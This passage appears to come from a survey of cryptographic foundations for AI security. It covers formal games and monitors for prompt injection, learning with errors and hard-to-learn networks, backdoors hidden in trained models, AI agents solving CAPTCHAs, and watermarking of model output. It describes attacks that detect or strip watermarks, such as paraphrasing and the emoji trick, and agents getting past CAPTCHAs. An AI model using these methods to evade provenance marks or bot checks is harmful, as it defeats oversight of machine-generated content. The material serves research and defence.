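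Some theorems hold for any φ. Villa and colleagues proved one about a system in which one model proposes answers and a second accepts or rejects them. If each works correctly with probability 99%, the combination does so with probability at least 98%, and a similar sum limits the attacker's advantage. This helps designers reason about a system's parts, but someone still has to show that the second model recognises harmful answers under attack, and without a computable φ they can't test that by running the game. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They stress that the same action can be legitimate or a violation, depending on who asked for it and why, and they define four security properties that take this into account. To check these properties, they introduce "oracle functions" that determine whether they hold as the agent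 works.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) defines a successful attack by a check that a program can run, rather than by harm. In its game for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, the challenger picks a long random string. The injected instruction is to output this string, and the attack succeeds if the string appears in the agent's answer. A 128-bit string will practically never appear by accident, so anyone can score the game. However, an agent would count as compromised if it quoted the instruction in full while warning its user, and an agent that ignored the string but obeyed an order to delete files would pass.

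*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent, much as differential privacy compares two data sets, so it does not have to define harm. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, which allows or blocks each use of a tool, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection lets an attacker distinguish two values of the user's data only when the reference agent would also let the attacker distinguish them. The idea comes from research on processor flaws such as Spectre, where the reference is a processor that executes instructions strictly in order.

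Suppose Alice's agent may send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an email tricks the agent into sending the calendar, that is not a breach, because a genuine request would have got the same information. An email that makes the agent also send a password reset code does cause a breach, since the reference would never send one. Dongol gave a machine-checked proof that an agent is secure in this sense if its monitor withdraws every tool an injection could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

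If Alice approves the exact text of each reply, an injected message goes out only when the secret equals that text. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the secret matches, so the timing reveals whether it does.

The definition covers data leaks but not attacks that make an agent do damage without revealing anything. A monitor that blocks every action satisfies it trivially, so designers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job. The definition also requires a trusted planner to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Agents that decide each step as they go have no such plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

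## Choosing a hardness assumption: lattice problems and learning problems

Differential privacy needs no hardness assumption, because its guarantee holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. Few other goals in cryptography can be met without one. Someone who wants to encrypt long messages with a short key, or to prove that a class of functions is unlearnable, has to choose a problem and assume it is hard.

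A problem used for cryptography must be hard on random instances, whereas hardness results in learning theory usually concern the worst case. *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of an algorithm that learns every DNF formula with an even number of variables, and all but a few scattered formulas with an odd number. Under the standard definition, this algorithm fails to learn DNF formulas, yet it would break a cipher based on them for almost every key.

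Cryptographers also prefer exactly stated problems that many people have tried for years to solve without success. The assumption should suit the theorem, too. To fit RSA into a small formula, Kearns and Valiant had to pad each example to millions of bits. Neural networks compute weighted sums, so a problem about linear equations suits them better than RSA does.

### From a hard learning problem to a cipher

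In 1991 Rivest reported that negative results in learning theory had had no impact on the design of ciphers, since most of those results already depended on cryptographic assumptions. Two years later, Blum and colleagues did the reverse by assuming that a class of functions is hard to learn and building ciphers from it. To do this they had to change the definition of learning. In their version, the learner tries to predict a function drawn at random from a known distribution, and it succeeds if it predicts new values noticeably better than a coin flip.

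Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret function f from such a class. To send a bit b, Alice tries random inputs until she finds an x with f(x) = b, which takes two tries on average, and sends x. Bob decrypts by computing f(x). An eavesdropper who has seen some messages along with their encryptions has labelled examples of f. To read the next bit, she would have to predict f on a new input, which the assumption rules out. The cipher is about as simple as the function, but Alice has to send a whole input for each bit.

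Blum and colleagues also proposed a specific function class, in which the secret is a subset of n bit positions and an input's label is 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in those positions. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has three 1s there, so its label is 1. Each label is then flipped with a fixed probability, such as 11%. Finding the subset from such examples is now called the learning parity with noise problem.

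This problem has no weak secrets. Given noisy examples for some subset S, an attacker can pick a random subset R and flip the label of every input that has an odd number of 1s in R. The relabeled examples correspond to the subset of positions in S or R but not both, which is completely random. An algorithm that works for random secrets therefore works for every secret.

The assumption gives a simple pseudorandom generator. With 500 positions, 2,000 inputs and a noise rate of 11%, the seed contains the secret subset (500 bits), the inputs, and a compressed list of the 220 labels to flip (about 1,000 bits). The output consists of the same inputs and their 2,000 noisy labels. Leaving aside the inputs, the generator turns about 1,500 random bits into 2,000 bits that look random.

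Blum and colleagues cited the assumption's close relation to decoding random linear codes, a long-standing open problem, as evidence for it. Kearns had also proved that a broad family of statistical algorithms, which included every noise-tolerant learning algorithm then known, cannot learn parities. The next section describes how codes based on noisy parity are used to watermark text.

### Linear equations with errors

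In 2005 Oded Regev extended the problem from bits to larger numbers and called it learning with errors, or LWE. In the definition given by Regev (2024), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, a revised version of the original paper, the secret s is a list of n numbers modulo a prime q. Each sample contains a random list a of the same length and the number

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e (mod q),

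where ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. The task is to find s.

If q = 17 and the secret is (3, 5), then for a = (4, 7) the sum is 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47, which leaves remainder 13 when divided by 17. With an error of 1, the published number is 14.

Without errors, two samples are enough here. Let the second be a = (2, 5), whose exact value is 31, or 14 modulo 17:

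4s₁ + 7s₂ = 13
2s₁ + 5s₂ = 14

Subtracting twice the second equation from the first gives −3s₂ = −15, so s₂ = 5. The second equation then becomes 2s₁ = −11, which is 6 modulo 17, so s₁ = 3.

If we use the published 14 in the first equation and leave the second one correct, elimination gives −3s₂ = −14. Modulo 17, the solution is s₂ = 16, which leads to s₁ = 1. An error of 1 has changed the answer from (3, 5) to (1, 16). Dividing that error by −3 would make it smaller in ordinary arithmetic, but modulo 17 it becomes 11, because −3 × 11 = −33 leaves remainder 1.

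An attacker can still break this toy example by trying all 289 possible secrets. If the errors are always −1, 0 or 1, a wrong secret fits each sample with probability 3/17, so the chance that at least one wrong secret fits all six samples is below 1%. If the secret had 500 entries instead of two, a modest number of samples would still determine it, but the attacker would have about 10^615 candidates to try.

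In parity with noise, errors build up as elimination adds labels together. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of k labels is right with probability 1/2 + 0.8^k/2, which is 55% for ten labels. For 100 labels, the probability exceeds 1/2 by about one part in ten billion, so an attacker would have to repeat the elimination more than 10^19 times to get one bit of the secret.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better attack, which searches an enormous number of samples for groups of about √n whose inputs cancel in all positions except one. With n = 100, a group of ten lets the attacker guess one bit of the secret correctly 55% of the time, and a few hundred such groups are enough to determine the bit. The time and the number of samples grow as 2^O(n/log n), which is slower than exponential but faster than any polynomial. A similar attack on LWE takes 2^O(n) time.

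Regev also built a public-key cipher from LWE, in which the public key is a list of samples. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of samples and, if the bit is 1, adds about q/2 to the last number of the sum. The samples (4, 7; 14) and (2, 5; 14) add up to (6, 12; 11), which encrypts 0. To encrypt 1, the sender adds 8 and sends (6, 12; 2). The secret's owner computes 6 × 3 + 12 × 5 = 78, or 10 modulo 17, and subtracts it from the last number. The result is 1 for the encrypted 0, which is close to 0, and 9 for the encrypted 1, which is close to half of 17. Decryption works as long as the sum of the errors stays below about a quarter of q.

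Rivest remarked that a little noise can make both codebreaking and legitimate decryption infeasible. In Regev's cipher, the noise stops only the codebreaker, because the owner of the secret can round it away. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST adopted an encryption standard based on a variant of learning with errors (LWE). Most homomorphic encryption relies on LWE or its variants.

### The link to worst-case lattice problems

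A lattice is a regular grid of points that can all be reached by adding and subtracting a few vectors. The vectors (9, 4) and (11, 5), for example, generate all points in the plane with whole-number coordinates. The shortest nonzero vector in this lattice has length 1, although neither of these two vectors is short. In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to find or even closely approximate the shortest length. Known polynomial-time algorithms can be wrong by a factor that grows almost exponentially with the dimension.

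Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any lattice to within a polynomial factor. If this approximation problem is hard for quantum computers on even some lattices, then random LWE instances are hard too, so a designer can generate keys at random without searching for hard instances. No such theorem is known for factoring, so RSA users have to choose their primes with care.

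The theorem requires errors wider than 2√n, about 45 for n = 500, so it does not apply to small errors like those in the toy example. It also requires q to be larger than 2√n, which excludes parity with noise. Regev left open whether parity with noise is hard and conceded that the failure to prove it might mean the problem is easier than people believe.

One step makes the proof quantum. It uses a procedure that finds the nearest lattice point to any location close to the lattice. A classical computer can create such a location by picking a lattice point and moving a short distance away, but the procedure then seems to give it only the point it already knew. A quantum computer can use the same answer to erase the point from its memory reversibly, which the rest of the proof needs. In 2009 Chris Peikert found a classical use for the procedure. If it can always recover the original point from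 a certain distance, the lattice cannot have a very short vector. Peikert's version needed an exponentially large q, and Zvika Brakerski and colleagues removed this requirement in a 2013 paper.

All this still depends on a conjecture about lattices. Regev's only evidence that quantum computers cannot solve these problems was that nobody had found a quantum algorithm that beats the classical ones. The schemes in use save space by using specially structured lattices, which require a separate assumption. AI systems found new results about these lattices in 2026 (see the section on attacking ciphers).

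### Neurons and mixtures that are hard to learn

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov soon brought LWE back to learning theory. They used it to show that intersections of halfspaces, a simple kind of neural network, are hard to learn, but their proof needed a specially constructed distribution of inputs. Joan Bruna, Regev and colleagues then introduced a continuous version, CLWE, in which the inputs are Gaussian. The secret is a vector w of length 1 in d dimensions. Each sample contains a Gaussian vector a and the number b = γ⟨a, w⟩ + e (mod 1), where (mod 1) means that only the fractional part is kept. The number γ determines how fast b cycles as a moves in the direction of w.

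Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, applied this to the function cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩), a neural network with one neuron. Suppose an efficient learner can predict this function slightly better than a constant guess does, even if the labels are a little noisy. Given a set of pairs (a, b), one can replace each b with cos(2πb) and run the learner. The missing whole-number part of b doesn't matter, because adding a whole number to b leaves cos(2πb) unchanged. As in Valiant's argument about pseudorandom functions, the learner succeeds on CLWE samples and fails on random ones, which distinguishes the two. By the theorem of Bruna and colleagues, this would solve worst-case lattice problems.

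The result applies when γ is at least 2√d. In 100 dimensions, this means the function goes through at least 20 cycles within one standard deviation. At γ = 20, if a guess at the direction w is off by one degree, the resulting function has a correlation of 0.09 with the true one, and at two degrees the correlation is below 0.0001. Gradient-based training improves a guess in small steps, so it gets almost no signal until the guess is nearly right. Earlier papers had shown that such training fails. Song and colleagues extended this to every polynomial-time algorithm, provided the lattice problems are hard. An ordinary network with one hidden layer can approximate the cosine neuron, so the result also concerns more common architectures.

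The pairs in CLWE can also be turned into a clustering problem by keeping only the vectors a whose b is close to 0. For these vectors, γ⟨a, w⟩ is close to a whole number, so they lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to w. With γ = 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, and about 120 of them lie within three standard deviations of the centre. Each layer is a flattened Gaussian, which researchers call a pancake. From most other directions, the data look like one ordinary Gaussian cloud. An algorithm that accurately estimates the density of any mixture of Gaussians would detect the layers and so solve CLWE.

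Bruna and colleagues had shown in this way that mixtures of about √n Gaussians in n dimensions are hard to learn. The best known algorithms are efficient only for a fixed number of Gaussians, so a wide gap remained. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, narrowed it by converting LWE samples directly into CLWE samples. Their conversion adds a little Gaussian noise to the whole numbers in a and b to make them continuous, reshapes the evenly spread entries of a into Gaussian ones, and then rescales and rotates the secret. The number of layers depends on the length of the LWE secret, so they used secrets in which most entries are zero. Cryptographers who study leaked keys had already developed tools for proving that LWE stays hard with unusual secrets.

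If LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, mixtures of n^ε Gaussians are hard to learn for every fixed ε > 0. If LWE takes almost exponential time, as most cryptographers believe, even mixtures of slightly more than log n Gaussians are hard to learn.

### Lattice algorithms for noiseless data

The noise in these problems is essential. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published the LLL algorithm, which quickly finds fairly short vectors in a lattice. Zadik, Song and colleagues applied it to a mixture of two infinitely thin pancakes in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021). Each point's position along a hidden direction is exactly +1 or −1, and the task is to recover these labels and the direction. Earlier efficient algorithms needed about d² samples in d dimensions. Researchers believed this many were necessary because they had proved that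 two powerful families of algorithms (sum-of-squares and low-degree polynomials) fail with far fewer. LLL needs only d + 1, which in 100 dimensions means 101 samples instead of roughly 10,000.

In two dimensions, for example, suppose the points are (0.2, 1.1), (−1.4, −0.2) and (1.56, 0.08). Any three points in the plane satisfy a linear relation, and here 2 times the first plus 17 times the second plus 15 times the third is zero. Their signed distances along the hidden direction, which are the labels, must satisfy the same relation. Each label is +1 or −1, and 2 − 17 + 15 = 0, so the labels are +1, −1 and +1 (or all three reversed). Solving for the direction gives (0.6, 0.8). With 101 points in 100 dimensions there are 2^101 sign patterns. Finding one that cancels amounts to finding an unusually short vector in a lattice, which LLL can do when the coordinates are known very precisely.

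If the distances are 1.01 or 0.98 instead of exactly 1, the signs no longer cancel and the method fails. Song and colleagues found the same sensitivity to noise for the cosine neuron, which LLL learns from d + 1 samples if the noise is exponentially small. Gaussian elimination likewise solves parity and LWE quickly when there are no errors, but fails when there are. Proofs that certain families of algorithms fail had suggested that the noiseless clustering problem was hard, but an algorithm outside those families solved it, so such proofs are limited evidence of hardness. A reduction from LWE applies to every efficient algorithm, but it relies on the conjecture that LWE is hard.

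Natural data rarely resemble the hard instances. In the example with γ = 20, rounding every coordinate to one decimal place would blur the layers together and leave an ordinary Gaussian cloud, which is easy to describe. The hard mixtures of Gupte and colleagues have evenly spaced centres on one line. Their theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that handles every mixture of a given size, but mixtures of a few well-separated clusters are known to be easy to learn. The results matter more for security when an adversary chooses the instance. Someone who trains a model for a client can hide a CLWE secret in it, and a later section describes backdoors that work this way.

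### CAPTCHAs, an assumption that expired

In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues proposed in *CAPTCHA* to base security on tasks that AI could not yet do. A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer can generate and grade, and that most people can pass but current programs can't. Websites needed such tests to keep out automated visitors. For example, when Slashdot ran a poll in 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science, students at MIT and Carnegie Mellon wrote programs that cast more than 21,000 votes for each of their schools, while every other school got fewer than 1,000.

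The definition closely follows the cryptographic pattern. It requires a proof that any program with a high pass rate could be used to solve a hard AI problem, such as reading distorted words. The test's code must be public, and only the random choices in each test stay secret. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore excluded a test that asks whether paragraphs from a secret book make sense, since anyone who obtained the book could pass it without advancing AI. They also made a win-win argument, like Micali's, that either the test keeps programs out or somebody has solved a useful AI problem.

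The meaning of "hard" changed. An AI problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that such a program is difficult to find. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many of those researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually. They argued that CAPTCHAs would still be useful, because a test has to resist programs only for the short time someone takes to answer it, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. Once a program solves one kind of puzzle, websites can switch to another.

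Websites have been switching ever since. By 2014 programs could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy. Sun's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that programs solved Google's image puzzles about 70% of the time in 2016 and every time in 2024. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), Teoh, Lin and colleagues tested a general agent on 26 types of visual puzzle without training it on any of them. It solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles.

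More recent agents do better, but unevenly. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Four models solved every text puzzle, and the best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across all types. It scored 62% on harder versions of five types. On eight types, its score fell from 88% to 24% when the test also checked whether the clicks and mouse movements looked like a genuine attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under these checks, at 45%.

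Training can close much of the gap between models and humans. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 9 billion parameters that initially solved 11.4% of puzzles across 20 types. It failed mainly because it seldom pressed the submit button. Training on 12,000 solved puzzles raised its score to 70.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 71.7%. Humans scored 94.1%, and three commercial models without this training scored between 49.4% and 69.2%.

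The newest models are even stronger. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game that parodies CAPTCHAs, using only the normal screen interface (unwire.hk, *CAPTCHA 驗證機制面臨過時危機 OpenAI GPT-6 Astra 零失誤全通 48 關人機測試*, 2026). But in the same month, Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) discussed a transcript in which one of Anthropic's most capable models took so long to pick the odd shape out of a set that the puzzle expired.

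Many puzzles on real websites also lack the proof that von Ahn and colleagues required. In one type, visitors rotate the middle of a picture until it matches the rest. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) describes a script by two researchers in Bern that solves this puzzle in 0.006 seconds, using circle-detection mathematics from the 1970s. The script got ten out of ten, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven. Breaking this puzzle doesn't solve an open AI problem, so the win-win argument doesn't apply to it.

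Mainstream CAPTCHAs now rely partly on how visitors move the mouse and time their clicks. The 45% in the test by Song, Su and colleagues suggests that these checks still help, although nobody had trained those models to pass them. These checks also tend to work better when bot writers don't know the rules, which conflicts with the original requirement that the code be public.

Factoring has a security parameter, the length of the number, so users can move from 1,024 bits to 2,048 if 1,024-bit numbers become too easy to factor. For CAPTCHAs, von Ahn and colleagues suggested repeating the test instead, since a program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. At the success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, a website would need about 25 puzzles, with three mistakes allowed, to let through 94% of humans and only 5% of attempts by the trained model. Few people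 would solve 25 puzzles to open an email account, and a bot that fails can try again.

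## Building with pseudorandomness: watermarks for AI-generated text and images

CAPTCHAs depend on tasks that programs cannot yet do, so they get weaker as AI improves. Watermarks instead use a hidden signal to distinguish machine output from human output. The company that runs a model adds the signal to the text the model generates, and anyone with the secret key can check for it later. The signal comes from a pseudorandom function, so its secrecy depends on the same assumption as ordinary encryption.

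A watermarking scheme consists of a modified way of generating text and a detector that takes the key and a text and outputs whether the text is watermarked. In MIT's notes for a 2026 lecture, the detector doesn't have access to the prompt or the model, because a teacher or moderator who suspects a text usually has only the text.

### Replacing the random choice

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random according to these probabilities. After "The meeting was", for example, "long" might have a probability of 70% and "dull" 30%.

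In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist then working at OpenAI, proposed taking the random numbers from a pseudorandom function. *TextSeal2* (2026) states the scheme formally. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. For every candidate token i, apply the pseudorandom function to the secret key, the last few tokens and i. The result is a number r_i between 0 and 1.
2. Output the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the model's probability for token i.

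Suppose r is 0.6 for "long" and 0.9 for "dull". Then 0.6^(1/0.7) is 0.48 and 0.9^(1/0.3) is 0.70, so the model writes "dull". If r were 0.7 for "dull", its result would be only 0.30 and the model would write "long".

Across many contexts, "long" is still chosen 70% of the time. The token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r_i)/p_i. When r_i is random, −ln(r_i)/p_i behaves like the waiting time for a bell that rings p_i times a minute on average. If one bell rings 0.7 times a minute and another 0.3 times, the faster bell rings first with probability 70%. *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* (Fu, 2024) gives an elementary proof and shows that the rule is equivalent to the Gumbel-max trick, a standard sampling method.

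The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is close to 1. If a person wrote the text, the key had no influence on the words, so the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each token then scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A human-written text of 400 tokens therefore scores about 400, with a standard deviation of 20.

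Now suppose the model wrote the 400 tokens, each time choosing between two equally likely candidates. It always took the one with the larger r, which scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 on average. The total is about 600, ten standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. A detector with its threshold at 500 would misjudge either kind of text less than once in 100,000 times. With four equally likely candidates, the average score per token rises to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08, and 100 tokens are enough for the same confidence.

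Predictable text carries almost no signal. If the next token has a probability of 100%, the model writes it whatever r is, so the average score stays at 1. If two candidates have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the average is 1.048. Over 400 such tokens the excess is 19, or about one standard deviation, and reaching ten standard deviations would take about 43,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of naming Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next.

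Anthropic expects computer code to carry a weaker watermark than most text, because much of it has to be exact. But in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson replied to a reader that most code offers plenty of choice, for example in variable names and spacing.

### Shifting the probabilities instead

In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermarking scheme that came from machine learning rather than cryptography. Wang (2025), *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, calls it the green-red watermark. The key and the preceding token seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, and then samples as usual. The detector counts green tokens. According to the notes *LLM Watermarking*, if a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, N tokens of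 unwatermarked text contain about γN green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Nγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 1/2, δ = 2 and the same 400 fair choices, the two candidates have different colours half the time, and the model then picks the green one with probability 88%. Overall, 69% of the tokens are green, an average of 276. Ordinary text would have an average of 200 with a standard deviation of 10, so the signal is 7.6 standard deviations. To reach ten, as Aaronson's scheme does, the model would have to pick a green token whenever either candidate was green.

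The shift also changes what the model writes. If a poor word has a probability of 10% and is green while the better word is red, its probability rises to 45%. Averaged over all colourings, the poor word appears 17% of the time instead of 10%. In return, the operator can raise δ to get a stronger signal from predictable text. The model also still chooses words at random after the key has coloured them, so it can give different answers to the same question.

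Aaronson's scheme loses that variety because the function returns the same numbers whenever the same few tokens recur, so a model given the same prompt twice gives the same answer twice. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark developed at Meta, builds on Aaronson's method and uses two keys to restore some variety.

### A watermark that only the key reveals

Repeated answers are also a security problem, because anyone can spot them without the key. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined an undetectable watermark using a game much like the one for encryption. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to give the adversary access to the original model or the watermarked one. The adversary may send as many prompts as it has time for, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, and wins if it correctly guesses which model it has. The watermark is undetectable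 if no efficient adversary wins with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

This definition also implies that the watermark does not measurably reduce quality. A benchmark or a panel of readers is a kind of adversary, and if it could reliably find that the watermarked model was worse, it could tell the two models apart, which the definition rules out.

Their construction makes sure that the pseudorandom function never gets the same input twice. It treats each token as a string of bits, so that every step is a choice between 0 and 1, and it works as follows:

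1. Generate the first bits with true randomness. For each bit, record how surprising it was, measured as −log₂ of its probability.
2. Once the total surprise is large enough, for example well above 128 bits, stop. The text so far is now so unusual that the model will practically never produce it again.
3. Use this opening block as a seed. For each later bit t, apply the keyed function to the block and t to get a number u_t between 0 and 1, and output 1 if u_t is at most the model's probability of a 1.

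Since each answer has a new seed, the numbers u_t look like fresh random numbers to anyone without the key. An adversary that wins the game could therefore tell a pseudorandom function from a random one, which is impossible if one-way functions exist. The detector isn't given the position where the opening block ended, so it tries every position.

In MIT's notes for the next lecture (2026), each bit scores ln(1/u_t) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u_t)) if it is 0. Ordinary text again averages 1 per bit, while watermarked text averages 1 plus the entropy of the choice, which is 0.69 for a fair coin flip and 0.056 for a choice between 99% and 1%. The random variation in the total score grows as the square root of the length. It is about 100 for 10,000 bits, so reliable detection at that length requires a total entropy of several hundred. Christ, Gunn and Zamir can therefore guarantee detection only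 for text with enough entropy. Every undetectable scheme has a limit like this, because a mark cannot be embedded when the model has only one possible answer.

The opening block is the weak point. If an editor changes one word of it, the detector computes the wrong seed and finds no watermark in the text that depends on that block.

### Codes that look random

Christ and Gunn introduced *pseudorandom codes* in 2024. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover the message even if some bits arrive wrong. This redundancy is usually easy to detect. A pseudorandom code also corrects errors, but nobody without the key can efficiently tell its codewords from random strings.

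The secret key in the main construction is a long list of parity checks, each covering t positions in the codeword. The public key lets anyone generate random strings with an even number of 1s in each check's positions. To make a codeword, the encoder generates such a string, flips a small share of its bits at random, and adds a fixed random string. The decoder removes the fixed string and counts how many checks still have an even number of 1s.

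Suppose t = 3 and the encoder flips 10% of the bits. A check comes out even with probability (1 + 0.8³)/2, or 75.6%. If an edit then flips 20% of the bits at random, the total error rate is 26% and the probability falls to 55.5%. Out of 10,000 checks, about 5,550 come out even. For a random string, the expected number is 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the mark is still easy to detect. A changed word affects only its own bits, and there is no opening block to protect.

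A codeword without its checks is an instance of learning parity with noise. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) assumes that this problem is sub-exponentially hard. A second version of the security proof assumes ordinary hardness and also that nobody can find the sparse checks hidden in the public key.

To mark text, the model biases each bit it writes towards the next bit of the codeword. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the model copies the codeword bit. If 1 has a probability of only 10%, the model writes 0 when the codeword has a 0, and writes 1 with probability 20% when the codeword has a 1. Since the codeword looks random, a 1 still appears 10% of the time. However, the text agrees with the codeword in only 60% of such positions, so predictable text is a very noisy channel, with an error rate of 40% here even before any editing.

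The method suits images better than text. Many image generators start from an array of random Gaussian numbers and turn it into a picture step by step. Gunn and colleagues kept the size of each number and used a codeword to set its sign. Each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the codeword fits in without errors, and the starting array still looks Gaussian to anyone without the key. To detect the mark, the software runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting array, reads off the signs and counts how many checks hold. Errors in the recovered signs come from this estimate and from any changes to the picture.

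### Breaking pseudorandom codes

The security proofs are asymptotic, so they show that attacks become infeasible as the codewords grow, but not how long a codeword has to be. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) works out how many operations attacks take at realistic lengths. Cryptographers usually want an attack to take at least 2^128 operations, which they call "128-bit security". The image watermark offered less than 46 bits in every setting. At a billion operations per second, 2^46 operations take less than a day. In one setting, 2^22 operations were enough to detect a watermark.

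The weakness comes from t, the number of positions per check. Larger checks are harder to find but tolerate fewer errors. With seven positions instead of three, the edited text in the example above would have only 29 extra even checks out of 10,000, well within the random variation. The published image scheme uses between three and seven positions.

One attack searches for the secret checks directly. Each check corresponds to t rows of the public key that add up to zero. With 16,384 rows and t = 4, there are about 3 × 10^15 combinations to try. The attacker instead splits the rows into two halves, lists the sums of all pairs within each half (about 34 million per half) and looks for sums that appear in both lists. There are thousands of checks and the attacker needs only a few, so even part of each list is enough.

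A different attack exploits the key-generation algorithm in Christ and Gunn's paper, in which the first 1% of the rows are random and every other row is the sum of t − 1 of them. For codewords of 131,072 bits and t = 4, about 130,000 rows are drawn from 375 million possible sums, so by the birthday paradox about 22 pairs of rows will be identical. The codeword has the same bit in the two positions corresponding to each pair, apart from noise. At a noise rate of 10%, the two bits agree 82% of the time rather than 50%, so anyone who has noticed the identical rows can detect the watermark.

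The last attack removes the watermark. Random edits sometimes flip a bit that the encoder had already flipped, which corrects the error. An attacker who has worked out which bits the encoder flipped can avoid them, so that every edit adds an error. If the noise rate is 20% and the attacker changes another 20% of the bits, 40% of the bits are wrong, compared with 32% after random edits, and with t = 3 the signal is almost six times weaker.

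Wang and colleagues proposed larger checks and a better way of generating keys to counter the attacks that detect the mark. They found no practical repair for the removal attack on text, because 128-bit security would need codewords of more than 2^24 bits. At 17 bits per token, that is about a million tokens, and they estimate the longest output of current models at about 33,000. They ran the text scheme on a DeepSeek model and found that text of reasonable quality had too little entropy for the original decoder to find the mark. They were more optimistic about images, although the guarantee of undetectability becomes weaker in practice.

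All three attacks start from the public key. A company could prevent them in this form by keeping that key secret, but then nobody else could add the mark.

### Removing a watermark

Attackers need far less mathematics to remove the watermarks now in use. They can translate the text into another language and back, have another model paraphrase it, or ask the chatbot to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis. In Aaronson's scheme, each word's r depended on the emojis before it, so the detector computes the wrong numbers once they are deleted.

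Ordinary editing has a milder effect of the same kind. If r depends on the four preceding tokens, changing one token spoils five scores. Changing 10% of the tokens at random leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores intact, and changing 25% leaves 24%. In the example with 400 fair choices, the signal falls from ten standard deviations to about six with 10% of the tokens changed, and to about two and a half with 25% changed.

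Better schemes can resist some of these attacks, but there is probably a limit. In 2023 Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem for strong watermarks, which are those that no efficient attacker can remove without making the output worse. Their proof makes roughly three assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt.
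- The attacker can make small random changes that often keep the quality.
- A long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

To remove a watermark, the attacker replaces a short passage, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats this many times. Eventually the text is close to a random choice among all good answers and no longer depends on the original text. A detector with few false alarms must leave most good answers unflagged, so it will most likely not flag this one. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme.

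Aaronson considers the assumptions plausible. The third is the easiest to doubt, since small changes may not lead from one correct proof to a completely different one. But an answer that allows few small changes also tends to have little entropy, and therefore little room for a watermark. Even if the assumptions hold, removing a watermark may take a lot of computation, since the attacker may have to generate and judge a very large number of changes.

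One response to an impossibility proof is to assume a weaker adversary. As its title indicates, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers attackers who can query the detector only in batches. It uses pseudorandom codes in an image generator's starting noise.

### What companies use and what the law requires

OpenAI implemented and tested Aaronson's scheme but did not release it. In a 2024 statement, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the company said the mark was too easy to remove by translation or rewording and could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Aaronson says OpenAI's leadership worried mostly about losing customers to competitors that didn't watermark.

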